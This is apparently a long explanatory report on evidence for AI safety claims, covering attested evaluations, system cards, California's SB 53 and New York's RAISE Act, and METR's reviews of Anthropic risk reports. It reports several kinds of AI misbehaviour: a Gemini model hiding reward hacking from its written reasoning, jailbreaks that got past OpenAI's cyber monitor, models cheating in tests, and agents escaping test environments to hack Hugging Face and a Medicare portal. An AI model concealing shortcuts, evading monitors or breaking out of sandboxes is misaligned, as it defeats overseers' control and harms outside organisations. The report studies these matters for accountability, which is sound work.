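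4. The enclave runs the test. The hardware signs a second statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
5. The enclave publishes that statement in a public register. Users who later talk to the model through another enclave can check that its hash matches the one in the register.

The last step would prevent a company from testing a cautious model and then selling a different one. It works only if the company also runs its public service in enclaves, which adds cost.

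The 2025 prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on ordinary processors. Producing 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor without an enclave. Most of that 48-fold difference came from the type of processor, since the enclave only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, which was tested with a different setup. The hardware can certify that a company made a compressed model from the full one, but not that the two will give the same answers to dangerous requests.

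*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test of a company's secret model on another organisation's secret questions. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a graphics processor with a built-in enclave. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, decrypted and evaluated the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private questions in the same way.

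Keeping the questions from Google matters because a developer that has seen a test may train on it, even by accident. Later models will then do better on those questions without being safer on others. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator has to trust the company to follow it.

The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. Enclaves are meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude, but here Google owned both the model and the cloud. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Some of its code for running the model was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Trask and colleagues disclose all this, and half of the paper's thirty authors work at Google. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can work this way, but weaker evidence that the method would stop a model owner determined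 to cheat.

Larger models are another difficulty because they run on several graphics processors at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review from April, noted that enclaves on these processors did not yet support work spread over several processors. It also warned of attacks that extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) called the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial".

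Even with perfect hardware, the certificate would show only that this model got this result on this test. In the earlier example, a working poison filter passes the outside test with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.2. A truthfully reported pass raises a reader's confidence that the filter works from 70% to 91%. Suppose the company would invent a pass a quarter of the time when its filter failed the test. A reported pass then has probability 0.925 if the filter works and 0.4 if it doesn't, so the reader's confidence rises only to 84%. Attestation rules out invented passes, so a reported pass again raises confidence to 91%.

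Attestation can't show that a test was well chosen. If the company and its auditor choose a test so easy that a faulty filter passes almost as often as a working one, an attested pass is little evidence that the filter works. The test must also include the parts of the product that the safety claim covers. If the filter runs outside the secure enclave where the test runs, the result applies only to the chatbot without its filter.

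An enclave also cannot reveal tests that were run elsewhere. Trask and colleagues cite the case of a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. A register of attested results would help prevent such selective reporting if the company had to enter every run, including failures.

### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this log for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. The model writes the log itself, and training can change what it contains.

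*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well without doing the task properly. For instance, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

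*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

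Someone who monitored only the words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in terms therefore greatly overstates even the fall in disclosed shortcuts.

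A scoring example shows why training would teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time and earns one point for success, so it averages 0.3 points. A shortcut always earns the point, but the model loses 0.8 points if its reasoning mentions the shortcut. The shortcut therefore scores 0.2 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, so it favours unmentioned shortcuts over both honest attempts and mentioned shortcuts. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

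Without the penalty on reasoning, open and silent shortcuts would both receive a reward of 1, so training would not directly favour silent ones. Google's comparison fits this, since mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run after the company had hidden the model's thoughts. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, but the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

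The change also weakens the reasoning as evidence. If a model that takes no shortcut never mentions one, then reasoning that mentioned no shortcut had a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.112, or about 9, in favour of honest work at the start of training. By the end, the ratio was 1 / 0.364, or less than 3. If the model had learned to hide every shortcut, the ratio would have been 1, and the absence of a mention would not have been evidence of honest work.

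If the model took shortcuts in 20% of tasks at first and in 25.2% after the 26% increase, then among tasks with clean reasoning, the share that concealed a shortcut would have risen from 2.7% to about 11%. The penalty mainly made mentions of shortcuts rarer, and a mention would still be a good reason to investigate.

Even if Google had recorded every line of reasoning in a hash chain and used an enclave to certify which model wrote it, the mentions would still have been missing. The compulsory ESG section in DWS's research notes similarly weakened the notes as evidence.

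Google could measure the silent shortcuts because it had evidence from the solutions as well as the reasoning. It gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy protects against direct pressure, but a model may also be able to control its reasoning for other reasons. Cheng points to a benchmark of this ability on which an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher than all current models. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Clean reasoning is less reassuring when a model can control it, though having that ability doesn't mean the model uses it to hide anything.

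The chatbot company could make the same mistake with its poison filter. Suppose it trains the next version of the chatbot to write answers the filter doesn't flag, and flagged answers fall from 1,000 a month to 200. The chatbot may have stopped helping poisoners, or it may have learned to phrase the same help in ways the filter misses. The company could find out which by having people read a sample of answers to known poison requests, as long as it never uses their judgements to train the chatbot.

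## What frontier AI developers publish and what the law requires of it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a standing policy on which risks the developer will test for and what it will do about them. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. Developers began publishing both voluntarily. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report on each new model, so a false or broken promise in either document can now lead to a fine.

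### The evidence in one system card

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could automate attacks on fairly well-defended computer systems, or find and exploit serious software flaws. OpenAI wasn't certain the model could do this, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added a monitor that blocks dangerous prompts and answers, and tracked accounts that repeatedly made such requests.

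| Claim or finding in the card | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model consistently exploits flaws in web applications | 90% on a public benchmark, compared with 87% for its predecessor | Test run by OpenAI |
| The monitor catches most dangerous answers | It caught 88.8% in a set of hard examples | Test run by OpenAI, with labels from human experts |
| Getting past the monitor takes a lot of effort | Testers found six complete bypasses in 1,375 hours | Test graded by OpenAI's own model |
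| The model seldom acts against its developer's intentions | Monitoring of internal use | Monitoring, with no count given |
| The model can't work alone for long periods | Substitute tests and expert opinion | Internal judgement |
| A skilled team can get past the monitor | A British government institute did so in about ten hours | Outside finding |

The test of the monitor is much better evidence than the poison filter's log, because OpenAI knew the correct labels for the test examples and could count the misses. Only 24.1% of the answers the monitor flagged were dangerous, so it raised about three false alarms for every dangerous answer it caught. OpenAI accepts this because it would rather block too much than too little. Some of the examples were attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor may do better on ordinary traffic. But the test set can't include types of attack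 that OpenAI hadn't yet discovered.

The monitor reads only what a faster classifier passes on. OpenAI reports that this classifier catches over 90% of cybersecurity content, but OpenAI chose the threshold to reach that figure, and the labels were synthetic. If another model wrote the labels, the figure shows only how often the two models agree. OpenAI also gives both systems a "reliability" above 99.9%. If that means they were running 99.9% of the time, it doesn't measure how accurately they classify content.

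OpenAI gave outside testers, called red teamers, six harmful requests and asked them to find a universal jailbreak, a tactic that would get past the monitor on all six. Of their 21 submissions, six succeeded completely and 14 worked on at least four requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the results. If GPT-5.2 misses the same kinds of harmful content as the monitor, the testers may have found more complete jailbreaks than the card reports. In a second exercise, testers submitted 279 reports of content they believed the monitor should have blocked. Two human experts had to agree before a report counted, and they confirmed 132.

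OpenAI concludes that bypassing the monitor takes a high level of effort. On average, the red teamers needed about 229 hours for each complete jailbreak. But OpenAI notes that the more skilled groups were faster, and the UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Given up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on 77.8% of a set of harmful requests. If every try had the same chance, a success rate of 0.75% per try would produce that result, so a monitor could stop more than 99% of attempts and still fail against a patient attacker. OpenAI expects its account restrictions to catch attackers who keep trying, but the reported result doesn't show whether they would. Although OpenAI supplied the requests and summarized the result, it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a failure of its own safeguard.

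The weakest evidence is for the claim that the model lacks long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI admits that it has no robust test for this and relies on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Elsewhere in the card, it reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours, but it doesn't mention this result when discussing autonomy. The result is relevant, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because the center's experts may have guided the model.

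A developer also has a reason to conclude that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, since finding them can delay a release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that systems lack relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a developer under such pressure is more likely to declare a dangerous model harmless, which lowers the declaration's likelihood ratio. An outside reviewer can help, as the research organisation METR has tried to do with Anthropic's risk reports.

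As evidence for its claim about the model's intentions, OpenAI cites a system that checks its staff's use of Codex. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, alerts or confirmed problems, so a reader can't distinguish a million clean sessions from a few hundred alerts that nobody investigated. The system also checks sessions only afterwards, which OpenAI concedes would not be enough for the formal report on safeguards that its framework can require.

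### 412 claims and twelve frameworks

*From Claims to Compliance*, a paper by Mahule at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, rated 412 claims on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a project that runs standard tests on language models. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

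Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the main figure, which is almost exactly the range you get by treating the 412 claims as unrelated. But each document contributed about four or five claims on average, and a developer who supports one claim properly probably supports the next one too, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger. The sample also differs from the system cards of frontier developers, which often run to dozens of pages. The study is good evidence that unsupported safety claims are common in AI documentation, but it doesn't show how common they are at OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether a claim is well supported also doesn't settle whether it is true.

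*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers published all 780 individual scores, with their reasoning and the passages they relied on for each, so companies can challenge specific scores.

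Low scores are unsurprising when a young industry has to meet standards from much older ones, and one of the researchers was also the lead author of the standard they used. A second calculation partly addresses these objections. A company that matched the best practice any of the twelve had already promised on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where it would score 75% against a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These governance practices exist in many other industries and don't depend on new research into AI.

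The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a short framework could score poorly. They are more useful for judging whether outsiders can hold a company to its commitments. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. For important steps like pausing development, most used phrases such as "may consider", which a company could hardly violate.

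Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, gives an example of a promise specific enough for a company to break. In August 2025, xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could compare the score with the limit, but vaguer frameworks rarely allow such a check.

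### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, turns these promises into legal duties. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA's archive copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The strictest duties are for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

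A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law requires it to follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

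The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, and a system card can serve as one. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The company can redact trade secrets and security details from published documents if it explains the type of redaction and keeps the full version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

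Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Any developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. Starting in 2027, the public will see only anonymized totals.

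The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation or a serious danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed this group. The new protections wouldn't cover a marketing employee at OpenAI who found that a published test result was wrong, although California's older and more general whistleblower law might.

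A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The limit was $10 million in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis, which also lists the good-faith exception among the changes. Gallagher compares the penalty with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. The same share of a $100,000 net worth would be about 14 cents. Bad publicity probably matters more to OpenAI than the fine.

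Requiring a company to follow its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic had detailed commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy but published a separate, less detailed framework to satisfy SB 53. That document defined levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. The policy writer Dean Ball, however, has argued that the law's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set the standards. Both arguments have merit, and a law could let companies choose their tests while still requiring each threshold to be specific enough for an outsider to check.

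### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. A law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026. The main differences are in what developers must tell the state.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
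|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Statement filed with the state | None | Identity, contact details and, for some companies, ownership |

According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file the disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the developer must renew the statement every two years and help pay for the office that supervises it. The statement is a register entry and contains no evidence about safety. The department's power to add reporting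 and publication requirements could matter more, because the department could ask for raw test results or counts of alerts without a new law.

The department will share enforcement with New York's Attorney General, according to Davis Polk. Before the final text was ready, JD Supra reported plans for fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits.

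### What California can check

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know most about their own models, so the law relies on them to design safety practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The evidence should later help legislators write better rules. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

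The text of SB 53 largely supports this objection. An official can check whether a framework exists, whether it covers the ten subjects and whether a system card appeared on time. The official can also compare the card with the framework and read the confidential summaries about internal use. But the law doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services test a model or demand the data behind a summary. The Attorney General could obtain documents in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to bring one.

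For GPT-5.3-Codex, the state could therefore confirm that OpenAI published its tests, but not that it reported them correctly or ran no others. Ziosi and the other writers want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluations and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Since contributing to their report, one writer has moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, a reminder of how few experts there are.

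### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework called for special safeguards to stop models with High cybersecurity capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but didn't appear to have those safeguards in place.

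OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in the substitute tests, and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

OpenAI had conceded that its monitoring fell short of what the framework would require for internal deployment risks. Its defence therefore depends on its reading of the framework and its judgement about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the documents unambiguous. OpenAI may have intended its reading from the start, but it published that reading in the same document that relied on it. A clarification published before the model was tested would have been much stronger evidence. On autonomy, the Midas Project points out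 that OpenAI's previous model led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement, but it is no more direct a test of autonomy than the substitutes OpenAI used.

SB 53's good-faith exception may not help OpenAI much here, because it applies to misleading statements and the law has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was right, and a sincere mistake might only reduce the fine. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty has become public.

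A second allegation, in September, concerned OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company had published for legal purposes in May. It sets risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised to assign each new model a tier from one to three in every category. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6, an earlier preview of that model, or GPT-6 Astra, and counted at least three violations during the year. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had published results under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but according to the Midas Project that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

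Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them or never assigned them. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the tiers with the dates of the decisions. Both allegations came from comparing public documents, so SB 53 has at least given outsiders documents to compare. The Midas Project would have had no grounds for its allegation if OpenAI had promised only to "consider" risk tiers.

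### Incidents outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that SB 53 didn't require disclosure of the incident. California also said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local.

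A model can break into another company's computers without its developer having to tell the state, because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control and the theft or alteration of model weights count only if someone dies or is injured. Another kind of incident requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The last kind requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk.

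OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI deserves some credit, but staying silent would have been risky because Hugging Face could have gone public. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, complaining that the company had not confirmed that its test environment was isolated. The letter cites a Reuters story whose sources said OpenAI took a week to notice the attack. California's 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

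In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to watch for attacks on other organisations' confidential data. Fortune (2026) quotes the head of an AI control company, who warns that these requirements could force OpenAI's competitors to spend heavily on safety. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to support the requirements, but they would still close a gap in the law.

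By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These reports are valuable because they describe failures in enough detail for others to learn from. The total is much less useful, because nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and what share of them OpenAI checked. A competitor that has published no cases may have safer agents, or it may not be checking for misbehavior.

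An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since nobody was injured. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California and might never have reached Australia. A duty to notify the victim would have been more useful.

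The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun to use its older consumer protection powers to investigate AI developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including records on incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not anyone has died, and it can compare a company's public claims with its internal records, as the SEC did with DWS's statements about its ESG Engine. The inquiry is not a finding that either company misled anyone.

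### How judges came to trust employers' policies

If such cases reach court, judges will have to decide how much weight to give a safety framework. American judges faced a similar problem after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination but left employers to work out how to comply. Many employers created anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, then cited them in court.

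*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) looked for judicial deference in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges defer in this sense when they infer from the existence of a policy or procedure that the employer didn't discriminate, without seriously examining whether it works. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the employees suing had little power, and when judges had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. Employers' own ideas of compliance gradually became part of the law meant to govern them, a process the paper calls legal endogeneity.

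*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, a later article by Krieger, Best and Edelman, used statistical models on the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on such structures. Some of these employers may have won because they had better cases, since a judge who finds an employee's evidence weak may also be more willing to praise the employer's procedures. The data can't fully separate the two explanations, and court opinions leave out disputes that people settled or never took to court.

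The comparison with AI is closest when a judge must decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. As with an employer's motives, the judge can't observe this directly, and a published framework is an attractive substitute. But SB 53 makes publishing a framework a duty in itself, so a judge would be right to accept the document as proof that the developer met that duty. The Attorney General is also a far more powerful opponent than most employees who sue. Judicial deference seems more likely in an ordinary lawsuit, such as a negligence claim by someone injured in an attack that a chatbot helped to plan. The developer could then present its framework, system card and certificates as proof of care.

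Having a safety framework would be weak proof that a company is careful, because SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to have one. A judge would learn more from records of how the company used its framework, such as a record of delaying a release because a model had failed a test.

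## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A system card gives a developer's test results but mostly leaves readers to work out how dangerous the model is. In a risk report, the developer claims that the risk from its models is below a stated level, such as "very low", and lays out its evidence and reasoning. A reader who rejects the conclusion can then point to the step they think is wrong.

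Anthropic published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), in October 2025. It covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions, rather than a user's misuse, contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic presented the report as practice for future obligations under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and concluded that the risk from its models in summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the pilot and has since reviewed all or part of three more reports. It saw material that Anthropic doesn't publish, so its reviews give outsiders some idea of how well a developer's internal evidence supports its claims.

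### How the argument is built

The pilot report covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic listed nine pathways from a model's actions to a later catastrophe, such as damaging safety research or distorting decisions inside a government. For each pathway, Anthropic named the factors that reduce the risk and estimated their strength. Three general claims support all nine estimates: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it can't reliably conceal what it is doing on such tasks, and it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

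If each of the nine pathways had at most a 0.1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the total risk would be at most 0.9%. METR accepted that nine low risks would mean a low risk overall. But the nine estimates share much of their evidence, so one mistaken claim could raise several of them at once. METR found this weakness in Anthropic's next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. For three of its eight pathways, that report relied on the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of whether the model has harmful goals. METR didn't think the assessment was sensitive enough to give strong assurance.

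In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The first claim is reassuring only to the extent that the second is true. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the model has dangerous goals. A clean result lowers that to about 0.2% if the assessment would miss such goals one time in ten, but only to about 1% if it would miss them half the time. METR agreed with the first claim and marked itself "uncertain" on the second in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

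Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 required regular risk reports. The reports now also cover chemical and biological weapons and the automation of research and development (R&D), which could make AI progress dangerously fast. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) still sets out the sabotage argument claim by claim. The next report, in August, was 186 pages long.

### What METR could see

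*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists six things readers need to know to interpret an AI evaluation: who the auditors are, what they examined, what methods they used, what access they had, what protected the process from interference, and how others can review the result. The paper also found that most existing evaluation reports left out important details, such as conflicts of interest and the level of access. METR's reviews include much of this information.

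| Anthropic's report | METR's review | Unpublished evidence METR received | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on Opus 4 and 4.1 | August to October 2025, about ten weeks | Full report, internal review, samples of test data, written and spoken answers | Checked it for confidential information and changed nothing |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February to March 2026, about three weeks | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Could redact or veto it; METR reworded one minor point |
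| February 2026, R&D section | March to April 2026, about seven weeks | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | Could redact or veto it, but did neither |
| August 2026, misalignment section | Published 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto it, but did neither |
| August 2026, R&D section | Published 5 November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

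METR doesn't say in its first three reviews who paid for the work. After the results from Gujarat, a reader would want to know.

The veto could have created the same problem as when a company publishes only the tests it passes. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting METR say publicly, from the start, that a review was under way. If the review had not appeared, people could have asked why. METR said it wanted Anthropic to give up the veto in future and keep only the right to redact.

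METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions, which readers can't do for themselves. According to Anthropic (2025), its wider technical staff, an internal review team and METR could all read the text withheld from the public pilot report. METR found the redactions reasonable. Two redacted items mattered to its conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarize this information for the public, and the final report at least describes what Anthropic had shared. But METR could not verify the computing estimate.

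For the pilot, METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. For example, METR asked the company to confirm that it knew of no reason the model's test results would be especially misleading. METR then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five knowledgeable employees could have pointed out a false answer, a single interview would miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten interviews would miss it about 11% of the time.

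### Agreement on weaker grounds

In its reviews of the pilot, the Opus 4.6 report and both R&D sections, METR agreed that the risk was low, but its reasons changed. It thought the pilot's evidence was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. It agreed about Opus 4.6 partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By the February R&D section, it considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied substantially on evidence from elsewhere.

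METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 without the evidence from its weeks of public use. A company doesn't have this evidence when it decides whether to release a model. A few weeks without incident are also weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, though better evidence about whether a model has dramatic new abilities.

METR's most useful contribution to the pilot came from a follow-up question about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a misleading record, as it did in Google's training run. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic might not have looked again without METR's question, although METR didn't discover the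 issue by testing the model.

METR still thought Anthropic was somewhat overconfident about what its alignment tests could rule out. It asked the company to record incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers, to test its monitors on known examples of bad behavior, and to predict models' performance in advance. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new.

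METR had two major objections to the Opus 4.6 report. The first was that the model might recognize some artificial tests and behave differently in them, so Anthropic needed to measure how often this happened and how much it mattered. The second was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR also pointed to misaligned behavior that it or others had seen in tests. For instance, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, but warned that it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

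Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of the relevant activity on Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR recommended raising that to nearly 100%. If the monitored 10% is a random sample, Anthropic would have only a 41% chance of seeing at least one of five separate incidents. METR also recommended replacing the staff survey with more rigorous tests, and using several different AI models, ideally with human checks, for important reviews of training.

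During the review, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Both changes seem right, even though the mistake probably made the model look more dangerous than it was.

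Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after seeing METR's criticism, so METR (2026) published two reviews of it, one for each version. METR also wrote two reviews of the February R&D section, and the second accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends reading the original. Someone who read only the later review of either report would see fewer faults, because METR left out those Anthropic had fixed or was expected to fix.

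### Two claims in the February report

Anthropic argued in the R&D section of its February report that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model and could no longer support this claim. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

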